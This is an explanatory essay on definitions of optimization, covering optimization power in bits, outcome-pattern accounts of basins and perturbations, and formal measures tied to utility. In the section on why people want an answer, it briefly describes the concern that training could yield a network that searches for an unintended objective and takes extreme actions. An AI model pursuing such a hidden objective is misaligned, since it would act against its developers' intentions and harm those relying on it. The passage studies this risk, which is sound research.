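# What makes a process an optimizer: small targets, patterns of outcomes and stored objectives

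## The question and three kinds of answer

In mathematics and computer science, optimization is the search for the best, or nearly best, member of a set of options. Programmers use the word "optimizer" for particular algorithms that do this. Writers on evolution and artificial intelligence apply it more widely, to chess programs, natural selection, gradient descent (the stepwise procedure that trains neural networks) and sometimes a ball rolling downhill. They disagree about what makes something an optimizer. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, reports in *Defining optimization* that no formal definition has won acceptance, and that people mostly feel they know an optimizing system when they see one.

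### From an optimization problem to an optimizer

An ordinary optimization problem consists of a set of options and an objective. The objective ranks outcomes as better or worse, usually by a number to make as large or as small as possible. Solving the problem also requires a procedure that finds a good option.

Flint (2020) uses the square root of two as an example in *The ground of optimization*. The options are the real numbers. The objective is (x² − 2)², where smaller is better, and it is zero when x² equals 2. The procedure is gradient descent, which starts with a guess, computes the objective's slope there, 4x(x² − 2), moves the guess a little way downhill, and repeats. At a guess of 1 the slope is −4. With a step size of 0.001, the guess moves to 1.004 and the objective falls from 1 to about 0.984. Many steps later the guess settles at 1.41421.

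All of this is clear because somebody wrote down the options and the objective beforehand. The manager of a nail factory can do the same by choosing to judge the factory on nails produced per unit of cost. Nobody did this for a tree or a population of moths. An ingenious observer can do it afterwards for nearly anything that moves, and can describe a ball in a bowl as solving for the lowest point. And a program whose only line prints 1.41421 gives the right answer without comparing any options. The mathematics of optimization problems does not determine whether the ball or the one-line program is an optimizer.

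### Three accounts

On the target account, a process optimizes when it reaches outcomes that rank high in some ordering and would otherwise be improbable. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10²⁹ atoms. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a working car, and most of those would suit a driver less well than the Corolla does, so its designers hit a small target in a very large space.

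The account needs a preference ordering and a baseline, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, describes in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The preference ordering is a ranking of outcomes from worst to best that an agent holds or that an observer attributes to a process. The baseline is the probability each outcome would have without optimization. For the car, the baseline might come from randomly shuffling its atoms or its parts. Given both, one can measure how small the target was. Yudkowsky calls this measure optimization power and expresses it in bits.

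On the outcome-pattern account, optimization is a regularity in where a system ends up across starting points, disturbances or alternatives, regardless of how the system works inside. Flint's simplest example is a ball in a valley. A ball released anywhere on the slopes comes to rest at the bottom, even if someone knocks it sideways on the way down. The bottom is the target set, the set of states toward which the system tends. The slopes are the basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which it moves there. The knock is a perturbation, an outside change to the system's state while it is running. By contrast, moving one of several billiard balls a few inches while they are in motion is likely to change where they all stop.

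The internal account defines an optimizer by its mechanism, usually search guided by a stored objective. A stored objective is one that the system represents internally and uses to choose, not one that an observer infers from its behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) takes a view of this kind and includes planning algorithms among its examples. A route planner qualifies because it generates possible routes, estimates the travel time of each and keeps the quickest. The ball and the one-line program don't qualify, however good the program's answer is, because neither compares options.

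The target and outcome-pattern accounts overlap because both classify a system by its outcomes. Flint imagines a sealed chamber containing a building crew, food, materials and a blueprint. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the materials produce a house that matches the blueprint, so the crew counts as an optimizer under the target account. If someone from outside removes a wall, the crew replaces it, so the chamber as a whole also counts as an optimizer under the outcome-pattern account.

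The accounts require different evidence. Under the target account, a single finished house is enough for a verdict, given a ranking and a baseline. A single house is almost no evidence under the outcome-pattern account, because the regularity only shows over many runs, or over alternatives that somebody can reason about with confidence. But that account doesn't require anyone to say what the builders prefer, or to separate the optimizer from what it works on. Flint describes the contrast as one between robustness and improbability.

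In practice the distinction is less clear, because a baseline depends on which alternatives are counted. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) separates two kinds of process that are both called optimizers. A selection process, such as the training of a neural network, tries many options, scores them and keeps the good ones. A random pick from those options is a natural baseline. A control process gets only one path. A heat-seeking missile flies once, and the target it hits is small only in comparison with flights that never happened, so somebody has to decide which of those flights to count. This is a weakness in the target account, since animals, plants and most machines also get only one path.

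### Four questions under one word

Some of the disagreement about optimizers comes from failing to separate four questions: whether something optimizes, how strongly, for what, and whether it is intelligent or an agent.

Flint thinks the first of these has no sharp answer. He adds a robot to the example of the ball in the valley and gives it the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If a barrier blocks the slope, the ball alone stops there, but a capable robot lifts it over. The system with the robot withstands more kinds of perturbation, and Flint sees a continuum between the two systems rather than a boundary. One participant in *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, an exchange on the discussion forum LessWrong, similarly says that a thing is more optimizer-like the more reliably it reaches one target from any starting point and past any obstacle.

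Strength can also be measured in several ways. The measures in Dovetail's *Optimization* include how far up a ranking a system climbs, how long it keeps climbing, and how robust it is. A system can be strong in one respect and weak in another. For example, a ball in a deep valley returns to the bottom after very hard pushes, but a low fence can stop it from rolling back.

Measuring how far up a ranking a system has climbed also requires specifying the ranking. Demski points out that a controller's objective may not be written anywhere inside it, so an observer has to infer or stipulate one, and the measured strength changes with the choice. For example, a missile that does well when ranked by hits does badly when ranked by fuel left over.

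Yudkowsky distinguishes intelligence from optimization power. He defines intelligence as *efficient* optimization, and suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used. He can therefore call evolution stupid by human standards while admitting that no engineer can yet build a butterfly, because evolution took billions of years and a whole planet's living things to do it. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* offers a clearer example. A village idiot who is told the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can bring about far more of what he wants than Einstein can, but nobody would call him more intelligent than Einstein.

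Another definition ties intelligence to breadth. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) quote the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By that standard, a program that plays superb chess but can do nothing else is not very intelligent, though it is a strong optimizer in one domain (a kind of task or environment, such as chess or dam building). Muehlhauser and Salamon call this definition the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. The name can be confusing, because optimization power in Yudkowsky's sense can be very large in a single domain.

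Optimization is also distinct from agency. A tree grows toward its full size from a seed or a sapling, and keeps growing after someone cuts off a branch, so Flint counts it as an optimizing system. He does not count it as an agent, because it does not have one part that optimizes another. By contrast, he considers a network that identifies faces in photographs to be an AI system that does not optimize.

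### The problem of trivial targets

Suppose you flip a fair coin 30 times and get a jumbled sequence of heads and tails. The probability of getting exactly that sequence was 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. If you rank that sequence first and all the others equal last, the coin has hit a one-in-a-billion target, and you could do the same for any other sequence. More generally, *Defining optimization* points out that whatever any system does, someone can claim it was optimizing for exactly that.

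In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that without some narrow limit on possible preferences, one could explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preferences or other, though he added that this seems to cause little trouble in practice. Hubinger and colleagues describe such an objective for a brick or a bottle cap. It awards 1 for what the object in fact does and 0 for anything else, so the object always gets the top score. To avoid counting everything as an optimizer, a definition has to limit which targets count, and the three accounts do this in different ways.

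Yudkowsky sets the limit by message length. Describing a process in terms of a goal is worthwhile only if it shortens the whole description of what an observer sees, including the words that state the goal. Reporting the 30 flips directly takes 30 binary digits. Saying that a mind wanted that order takes the same 30 digits to specify the order, plus a few more to say that there is a mind. "It plays to win", said of a strong chess program, is a short message that narrows down the end of every future game. Yudkowsky also requires that no plainer description do as well. If a coin always lands heads, saying so is enough, without adding that the coin wants to.

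The outcome-pattern account rules out targets that are too specific by requiring the system to tend towards the same target repeatedly. Another 30 flips of the coin will almost certainly produce a different order, so the first order doesn't qualify as a target. To rule out targets that are too broad, Flint separately requires the target set to be small relative to the basin of attraction.

Even then, whether a system counts as an optimizer can depend on how one describes it. Flint says the billiard table is not an optimizer because a nudge changes the final positions of the balls. But the balls always end up at rest. If the state of the table includes velocities as well as positions, the states in which every ball is at rest form a small set, and the table returns to that set after every nudge. Flint's conclusion therefore holds only if one cares about where the balls are and not whether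 they are moving.

The internal account easily rules out the brick, since no part of it computes a score. But to apply this account, somebody has to look inside a system for a part that computes one, which may be very hard in a large neural network.

Yudkowsky's limit also has a drawback, which he accepts. Whether a description is the shortest useful one depends on what the observer can calculate. A mind that could track every event in a human brain could predict a person's actions without mentioning wants, and would not need to treat the person as an optimizer. In a LessWrong reference entry also called *Optimization*, which he last edited in May 2026, Yudkowsky describes optimization as a viewpoint that people take on a process. Anyone who thinks a chess program is an optimizer no matter who is watching has a reason to look for another definition.

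### Why people want an answer

One reason to ask what makes a process an optimizer comes from biology. Natural selection has no plan, but it retains chance mutations non-randomly, and over a few billion years the retained ones add up to a rabbit. Yudkowsky explains that creationists leave this out when they argue that there must be a designer because shaking a box of atoms will not produce a rabbit. On the target account, the results of selection look like very small targets. Anyone who uses selection to explain adaptation (the fit between organisms and the lives they lead) therefore needs to say what selection was optimizing for, if it was optimizing at all.

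The other motive comes from software. Hubinger and colleagues worry that training could produce a neural network that runs a search with an objective its programmers did not intend. If the search were powerful, the network might take extreme actions well outside its intended job. An engineer would like to recognize such a network before running it, but the outcome-based accounts are hard to use for this because they require outcomes, or at least a trustworthy simulation of them. Dovetail adds that even a correct formal definition might not yield a usable test, so it is also looking for approximate methods.

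### Putting the accounts to work

For any candidate, we can ask whether it qualifies as an optimizer, whether that depends on what is inside it, what its target is, and how strong it is.

A thermostat set to 20 °C illustrates these accounts. On the outcome-pattern account, the room, heater and thermostat together are an optimizer. The target set is a narrow band of temperatures around 20 °C, the basin of attraction is the range of colder temperatures from which the heater can bring the room back to that band, and an open window is a perturbation. The larger the drop in temperature the system can correct, the stronger an optimizer it is. The target account requires a baseline, and the obvious one is the spread of temperatures in the same room with the heating disconnected. The thermostat is then an optimizer to the extent that 20 °C would have been rare without heating, so it is a stronger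 optimizer in January than in May.

Neither verdict depends on what is inside the thermostat, but Hubinger and colleagues' verdict does. A real thermostat represents the temperature it is set to, but by their definition it is not an optimizer because it does not search. It switches the heater on when the room is too cold, without comparing possible actions. Demski thinks such a definition leaves out too much. He compares plants to very complex thermostats with no apparent target represented inside them, and still regards them as far more powerful optimizers than a bottle cap.

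## Chess players and the size of the target they hit

A strong chess program is an optimizer under all three accounts. Stockfish, a free program that plays better than any human, searches through possible continuations and scores the positions they lead to, so it satisfies the internal account. It wins from many positions and against many replies, as the outcome-pattern account requires. Random play would hardly ever beat a good opponent, so Stockfish's wins also count as small targets under the target account. This agreement makes chess a convenient case for examining the target account's numbers.

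### Predicting the win without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what he expects to observe when he believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a brilliant player. Suppose Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is much weaker than both, so he can't predict their moves. He can only guess that each will make whatever move looks best to Yudkowsky himself, and in any given position he would make the same guess for either man. He still expects Kasparov to win, because his belief in Kasparov's skill is a belief about how the game will end.

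This is possible because many different sequences of moves lead to a win, and a strong player chooses each move in response to what has happened so far. If an observer could narrow each of Kasparov's next 40 moves to three candidates, about 12 billion billion sequences would remain. The observer would have almost no idea which one will occur, but most of the likely ones end with him winning. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He can't predict each turn, but he knows where the car will stop. In billiards, by contrast, predicting where the balls come to rest normally means following every collision.

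Anyone who knew the true probability of every move by both players in every position could calculate the result of a chess game, just as someone who knows the probability of each bounce in a pinball machine can calculate where the ball will end up. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* contrasts the two cases, saying that the probabilities of Kasparov's individual moves don't determine the result. The contrast holds only for the probabilities a weaker player can supply, which are the same for Kasparov and Mr. G.

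### Counting the bits

Optimization power measures how improbable such an ending would be without the player. The first step is to rank the possible outcomes from worst to best. Next, take the outcome that occurred, find every outcome that ranks at least as high, and add up their baseline probabilities. Then take minus the base-two logarithm of the total:

OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), where the sum covers every outcome y at least as good as x.

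Here x is the outcome reached and p(y) is the baseline probability of y. Each time the target becomes half as probable, the score goes up by one bit.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023), a LessWrong post, gives an example in which a process reaches the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so their total probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because every outcome is at least as good as it. An outcome so good that only one random try in a million would match it scores log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits.

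The score depends on the baseline as much as on the rank. If the top two of the eight outcomes had a combined probability of one half, reaching the second best would score only 1 bit. Suppose a chess player who picks legal moves at random would beat a certain opponent once in a million games, while an average club player would win one game in eight. Beating that opponent then scores 19.9 bits against the first baseline and 3 bits against the second. Yudkowsky thinks people usually assume something like the second. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he notes that people give little credit for a solution that is obvious to a human, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it.

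The score also has a ceiling if the only outcomes are a win, a draw and a loss. Every win over the same opponent then scores the same, so Kasparov and Mr. G get equal scores for beating a beginner. Telling them apart requires a stronger opponent or more games. Ten straight wins, each with a baseline probability of one half, have a combined probability of 1 in 1,024 and score 10 bits.

Nine wins and a loss are harder to score because the definition allows two methods. Scoring each game separately and adding the results gives 9 bits. Ranking whole matches by the number of wins gives about 6.5, because the baseline probability of nine or more wins is 11 in 1,024. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes a related difficulty with systems that pass through many states. If the states are only ranked, they can't be added up, so someone has to choose a position among them,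 such as the median.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* argues that whether a high score is evidence of an optimizer depends on how probable the result would be with an optimizer, as well as by chance. Chance alone produces a score of 10 bits or more at most once in 1,024 tries, but if any optimizer that might be present would score at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that none was there. Likewise, if an unknown player narrowly beats a beginner after 90 clumsy moves, the win is improbable under random play, but it is also a reason to doubt that the player was Stockfish.

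### What "efficient" and "cross-domain" add

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The word "efficient" accounts for the resources used, which the number of bits leaves out. He suggested dividing the bits by the resources, but soon conceded that this is crude. Suppose one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Dividing gives both the same score. But blind guessing needs about 2⁴⁰ tries, roughly a trillion, to hit a 40-bit target, and about 2⁸⁰, roughly a trillion trillion, to hit an 80-bit one. The second mind used twice as many operations to hit a target that would take a blind guesser a trillion times as many tries. Yudkowsky suspects the second mind is better designed.

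Hanson proposed estimating, as economists do, how a system's output on a task changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. This requires a way to value the inputs and outputs. Yudkowsky replied that relying on market prices just leaves someone else to value them. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system counts as more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources.

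"Cross-domain" refers to breadth. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, was a specialist like the bee. It examined hundreds of millions of moves per second, but only chess moves. If the rules had let Kasparov win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table, and Deep Blue could not have foreseen or resisted the kick. Natural selection is broad, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, but inefficient, since it took an enormous number of real trials to do so.

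Breadth of ability is a matter of degree, since people are better at throwing spears than at writing software. The reference entry *General intelligence* attributes human breadth to the ability to learn many domains for which evolution supplied no instinct.

The formula for optimization power takes one ranking and one baseline, so it doesn't measure breadth. Deep Blue's wins would be just as improbable under random play if the machine could also build dams. Yudkowsky told Hanson that he did not equate intelligence with bits of optimization in a single arbitrary domain. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong discussion from 2012, one critic complains that "power" suggests a general capability when the score applies to one problem at a time. That complaint about the name is reasonable, but it gives no reason to deny that Deep Blue optimizes, so breadth seems to be part of intelligence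 rather than optimization.

The outcome-pattern account complicates this a little, because under it Kasparov's kick is a perturbation, and a chess player who could stop the kick would be more robust *at chess*. Breadth can therefore add to strength within a single domain. A broad optimizer might also be just a bundle of narrow ones, and *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* discusses whether a general optimizer for real-world problems could be anything else.

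### When supposing a target helps

Yudkowsky also connects the target account to prediction. In *Optimization*, he says it is generally useful to regard a process as optimizing when its behavior is easier to predict from its goals than from its internal state and exact actions. This applies his rule that a supposed goal should shorten the description of what an observer sees.

He contrasts Stockfish with a ball rolling down a rugged mountain. One can predict where the ball will stop by following the local slope and the ball's momentum until it drops into a pit. Supposing that the ball is trying to reach the foot of the mountain gives the wrong answer, because it doesn't steer around pits. (A ball in a smooth valley is a harder case, since "it ends up at the bottom" is a good forecast.) A human can't predict Stockfish's moves step by step, but supposing that it is trying to win works well,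 even though one could in principle know the program in more detail than the ball. Its moves make sense mainly because of how they lead to a win later.

Describing a player by its goal can shorten the record of its results. Suppose Stockfish wins 99 games out of 100 against human masters. Recording whether it won each game takes 100 bits if winning and not winning are treated as equally likely. A code based on the assumption that it wins 99% of the time needs about 8 bits, plus the bits needed to state that assumption.

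But "it wins 99% of the time" only summarizes a record, as "it always lands heads" does for Yudkowsky's coin, and neither mentions a goal. The idea that Stockfish plays *to win* is useful when conditions change. If Stockfish starts a knight down, or faces an opponent who makes an absurd move, its past results are a poor guide, but we can still predict from its supposed goal that it will take undefended pieces and avoid checkmate. For the coin, a goal adds nothing to the plain description. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives a condition that fits this difference. Supposing a goal works better than a mechanical explanation when disturbing a system makes its intermediate steps unpredictable in detail but leaves a narrow final outcome predictable.

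In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues define a formal score for how goal-directed a system is, partly because of concerns about harm from AI.

### Where the ranking and the baseline come from

The rules of chess rank the outcomes of a game. For most other processes, an observer has to infer the ranking, and Yudkowsky thinks of this as using up evidence. Some observations are needed to show that there is an optimizer, some to identify its target, and some to estimate its power. The inference is useful only if it makes the remaining observations easier to predict.

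Three variants of a gene can beat one another in a circle, A over B, B over C and C over A, so they can't be ranked from worst to best. Yudkowsky says one can't interpret a system as optimizing while it goes round such a circle. A commenter replies that apparent circles can be misleading. For example, a prisoner who can choose food, water or a book every few hours will sensibly vary their choices.

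The baseline causes more problems. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures*, the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, quotes the essay *Meaning and Agency*, which returns to the drive to the airport. The obvious baseline, a friend who turns at random at each junction, doesn't match the passenger's beliefs, because he expects to reach the airport whichever way the car turns. He has to imagine the same roads and car without the friend's competence. *Meaning and Agency* gives no general method for doing this, and suggests that any method may already need a way to detect agents. If so, the measure is more useful for checking a suspected optimizer than for finding one.

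Another objection appears in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. If optimization power measures surprise, then programmers who know exactly what their algorithm will do should find that it has none. A reply gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room would be tidy with probability 1/2048 without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits by tidying it. Someone who knows in advance that the robot will succeed calculates the same 11 bits, because the probability is for the room without the robot. One could estimate that probability by setting up the same mess and leaving the robot out.

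The reply answers the point about knowledge, but somebody still has to decide what replaces the robot, which could be nothing, a broken robot or a person with a broom. One commenter calls the choice of default probabilities more or less the entire problem. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and a baseline that reflects this already contains most of what one wanted to know about the task's difficulty.

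### Effort, and easy tasks with tiny targets

The formula doesn't measure how a process reached its outcome. The same commenter imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits.

Exhaustive search raises a similar problem. Given unlimited time, even a crude program that tries every option and keeps the best will always get the top score. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a defender of the measure replies that real systems don't have unlimited time. If somebody smashes an AI after a year and it is still searching, it has achieved nothing and scores zero. This reply works if the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and the time it has. Exhaustive search with ten minutes and exhaustive search with ten years are then different systems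 with separate scores, and the method has no score of its own. Similarly, Stockfish has no definite optimization power until we specify the computer it runs on.

A commenter raised the hardest case for the measure in 2008 by comparing two tasks. In the first, a program must output ten million identical bits. Only two of the 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the ten million bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits. Yet the second task is much harder than the first, which takes only a few lines of code.

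Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once. It would be the harder of the two for someone who could only submit random strings and hear "right" or "wrong". Someone replied that this changes the problem. If the tester graded each attempt from bad to good, and the solver could learn from the grades, the identical bits would still be much easier to produce than the song. If the tester reported how many bits at the start of the string were the same, a program could correct one bit at a time and finish within ten million tries, whereas blind guessing would need around 2^9,999,999. No comparably simple hint would lead the solver to a pleasant song.

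The predictive version handles this case better than the formula does. Ten million identical bits are like the coin that always lands heads, because "all zeros" is a complete description and adding that the program has the goal of producing zeros only makes it longer. Yudkowsky similarly answered that, for a single problem, stating the goal may take about as many words as stating the output.

Even so, the score usually doesn't measure how difficult a problem is. Another critic in the 2012 discussion compares subtraction with Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. If the answer to a subtraction is one particular string of 300 binary digits, and only one assignment makes a formula with 300 variables true, a random guess has a 2⁻³⁰⁰ chance of solving either problem, so both solutions score 300 bits. Yet a pocket calculator's method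 can do the subtraction, while nobody knows an efficient method for satisfiability in general. Optimization power measures how improbable a result would be under the baseline, which reflects difficulty only when no method is better than drawing from that baseline. That is rarely true of problems people want to solve.

### How much better is the outcome?

The formula uses only the order of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one is than another. In Yudkowsky's example, a single switch determines whether the world survives, and you don't know which way it is set. If both settings are equally likely, forcing the switch to the safe setting scores 1 bit, the same as calling one coin toss correctly.

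The opening post of *How to measure optimisation power* objects, conversely, that an AI might find a solution ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and would then be nothing to fear. A commenter attributes this to the problem being solved. If half of all solutions already achieve at least 99% of the maximum value, one bit is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits can hardly improve on it. The bits may therefore correctly measure how rare a solution is, but a separate number is needed to measure its value.

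*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to combine the two. It starts from the intuition that reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more when that outcome is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. Expressing this requires a utility function, u, which gives each outcome a number such that an agent choosing between gambles picks the one with the highest average. The zero and the unit of u are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, because multiplying every utility by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change any of the agent's choices. A sensible measure of optimization should therefore not change under these operations either.

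One proposal replaces "what share of the baseline probability lies in outcomes at least this good?" with "what share of the baseline's utility?", counting utility upwards from the worst outcome, w:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all outcomes ]

This score doesn't depend on the zero or the unit, but it fails on the example that motivated it. For the second best of three outcomes, the upper sum leaves out only the worst outcome, which adds nothing to either sum. The ratio is therefore 1 and the score is 0 bits, whether the second-best outcome is almost as good as the best or almost as bad as the worst.

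The post gives a different reason for rejecting the formula, which is that adding an imaginary, terrible outcome with probability zero can change the score. Adding such an outcome moves the score towards Yudkowsky's original score, although the post claims it can make the score as low as one likes. With three equally likely outcomes, for example, the score of the second best rises from 0 bits to nearly 0.58. The objection still holds, because something that can't happen shouldn't affect the score at all.

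A second proposal builds on work by John Wentworth, who showed how to turn a utility function into a probability distribution that favours good outcomes:

q(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Σ 2^u(y), with the sum over all outcomes.

Maximizing average utility is then exactly equivalent to minimizing the average of −log₂ q(x), which is measured in bits. But log₂ q(x) is u(x) minus a constant, so the number of bits depends on the scale chosen for utility. If one action has an average utility 3 units higher than another, it is better by 3 bits. Multiplying all the utilities by ten would make the difference 30 bits without changing the agent's preferences.

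### The impossibility result

*Optimisation Measures* (August 2023) instead starts by listing six formal conditions that a good measure should meet, then examines whether any measure can meet them all. The measure, OP(p, q, u), now compares the baseline p with q, the probabilities of outcomes after an action. E_q[u] is the average utility under q, and r is the probabilities after some other action. The table lists the conditions and shows how three proposals do on them.

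| Condition | What it requires | Yudkowsky | Altair | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in p, q or u never make OP jump | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scaling | OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for every α > 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translation | OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) for every β | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zero | OP(p, q, u) = 0 if E_q[u] = E_p[u] | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) if E_q[u] > E_r[u] | No | Yes | Yes |
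| Linearity | OP(p, λq + (1 − λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1 − λ)OP(p, r, u) for λ from 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | No |

A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". In particular, it should reveal something hard to see from utilities alone.

Yudkowsky's measure fails the zero condition. If the baseline chance of winning a match is one half, a win scores 1 bit and a loss scores 0, so a player who wins exactly half the time averages half a bit without improving on the baseline. The measure also fails monotonicity. Suppose a tournament is worth 4 for first place, 3 for second and 0 for third, with each place equally likely under the baseline. A player who always finishes second averages 3 and scores 0.58 bits, while a player who finishes first in half of tournaments and third in the rest averages 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

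The central result is that a measure satisfies all six formal conditions only if it has the form

OP(p, q, u) = E_q[v],

where v is the same utility function as u with a different zero and unit, and the zero is set so that E_p[v] = 0. The argument runs as follows. Linearity means that the score for an action is an average of scores for individual outcomes. Scaling and translation mean that those scores can't depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of u. Monotonicity means that they rank every gamble as u does, and by a standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern they must then be u itself, rescaled. The zero condition puts the zero at the baseline's average. A simple example is

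OP(p, q, u) = (E_q[u] − E_p[u]) ÷ (u(b) − u(c)),

where b is some outcome better than c. If an action raises average utility from 4 to 6, and b and c are worth 10 and 0, the score is 0.2.

A measure can satisfy the other six conditions, but only by being average utility under another name, which the seventh condition rules out as uninteresting. Whether average utility is uninteresting is a judgement. The post calls the impossibility result moderately strong evidence, and allows that a subtler choice of unit might still produce a worthwhile measure.

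The other option is to give up a condition. In 2012, Alex Altair tentatively suggested measuring optimization by the rate of change of average utility divided by the size of that average. The corresponding formula here is (E_q[u] − E_p[u]) ÷ |E_p[u]|, which depends on the arbitrary choice of zero for utility. A rise from 100 to 110 scores 0.1, but if we subtract 90 from every utility, the same rise is from 10 to 20 and scores 1.

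Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up linearity. It asks for the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would give a result at least as good as the actual one:

OP⁺(p, q, u) = the minimum of D(p‖p′) over all p′ with E_p′[u] ≥ E_q[u].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another: D(p‖p′) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x) ÷ p′(x)). Unnecessary disturbance doesn't count in an action's favor. When an action makes things worse, a matching term subtracts the smallest disturbance that would restore the baseline's average.

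If the baseline chance of winning a match is one half, raising it to 90% scores about 0.74 bits, and raising it to 99% scores about 2.33. A certain win scores infinity against any opponent the baseline player would sometimes fail to beat, so a player who is certain to beat a beginner and one who is certain to beat Kasparov both get the same score. They get different scores in Yudkowsky's bits, because the baseline chance of winning differs.

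Monotonicity is open to dispute. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* imagines wanting to maximize income and choosing between a menial job and a robbery at gunpoint that they would get away with. The job pays more, so monotonicity gives it the higher score, even though the robbery might be much harder to carry off. Someone replies that perhaps only useful optimization should count, so a person who pulls off a difficult crime for little money and no enjoyment hasn't achieved much. The two disagree about whether to measure an outcome's difficulty or its value, and no single formula will measure both.

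Altair has since argued for leaving utilities out of the definition. On his view, optimization is the movement of a system's state up an ordering, and only agents need utilities, because they have to choose between gambles. A chess player one point behind in a tournament has to decide whether to risk a loss for the chance of a win, and knowing only that a win is better than a draw and a draw is better than a loss isn't enough to decide. Gradient descent, in Altair's example, doesn't face this choice because it moves in whichever direction lowers the number it is minimizing.

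## A ball in a valley and systems that settle

A ball on the side of a valley has no preferences, and we can say where it will stop without a baseline. The outcome-pattern account starts from systems like this. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* gives the best-known version, which defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from anywhere in a broad basin of attraction towards a smaller target set, and continues to do so despite perturbations.

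The definition applies to a whole physical system, including whatever does the optimizing and whatever it works on. Flint thinks people discover optimizing systems rather than design them. On this view, the world already contains many basins of attraction, and someone who wants a result can move a system into the right basin and let it settle without further intervention.

### Four systems

If the valley has several hollows, the ball's target set includes all of them, and a knock may change which one the ball ends up in. The ball still reaches the target set after a change in position or speed, as long as it stays in the valley. Changing its shape can prevent this, since a cube would stay where it was. The basin ends at the ridge, and a ball placed beyond it rolls somewhere else. Flint says that a system "dies" when it leaves its basin in this way.

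The robot that lifts the ball over barriers helps the system withstand more kinds of obstacle, but it also makes the system vulnerable to more kinds of internal damage. Almost no microscopic change to a ball and a valley will stop the ball from rolling down, but one wrong bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot. Another might reverse a sign in its code, making the robot carry the ball to the highest point it could find. Whether the system is more robust with the robot therefore depends on which perturbations we have in mind.

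Flint's verdict that the billiard table is not an optimizer depends on ignoring velocities, as the opening section noted, and on what counts as part of the table. A commenter on Flint's essay points out that on a frictionless table the balls would keep bouncing until nearly all of them had dropped into pockets. If friction is an outside perturbation, the table tends towards having every ball in a pocket, and friction stops it from getting there. This description is strained, since a tendency that friction defeats in almost every game is hardly robust. Still, the definition doesn't specify whether friction is part of the table or an outside perturbation.

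A satellite is less chaotic than a billiard table, because a small push changes its path only a little. But it stays on the new path and has no tendency to return to the old one, so Flint says it is not an optimizing system. (Later in the essay he gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into. That seems to be a slip. Neighbouring states wind in towards a stable limit cycle, while a satellite that somebody pushes just follows a neighbouring loop.)

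The same commenter notes that whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on the target. Thin air slows a low satellite until it falls, so relative to the target "a scorched pile of junk on the ground" the satellite is like the ball in the valley. The air is part of that system, and any thrusters that hold the satellite in its orbit are a perturbation. If the target is the orbit instead, the satellite with its thrusters is the optimizing system and the air is the perturbation. We can't say whether the satellite optimizes until we choose a target and decide what counts as part of the system.

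### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimizing systems in three respects, one of which is robustness. Robustness is the number of ways one can perturb a system, and how far in each, without changing where it is heading. A self-driving car can recover from being shoved into another lane, but probably not from having its program scrambled.

Duality is the extent to which one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it works on. The separation is easy when a robot is moving a vase across a room. Someone else shifting the vase hardly affects the outcome, while minor damage to the robot can stop the process. A tree has no such division. Its DNA can't be singled out as the optimizer, because every cell has a copy, and the copies do nothing without the cells and the rest of the tree to gather water and energy.

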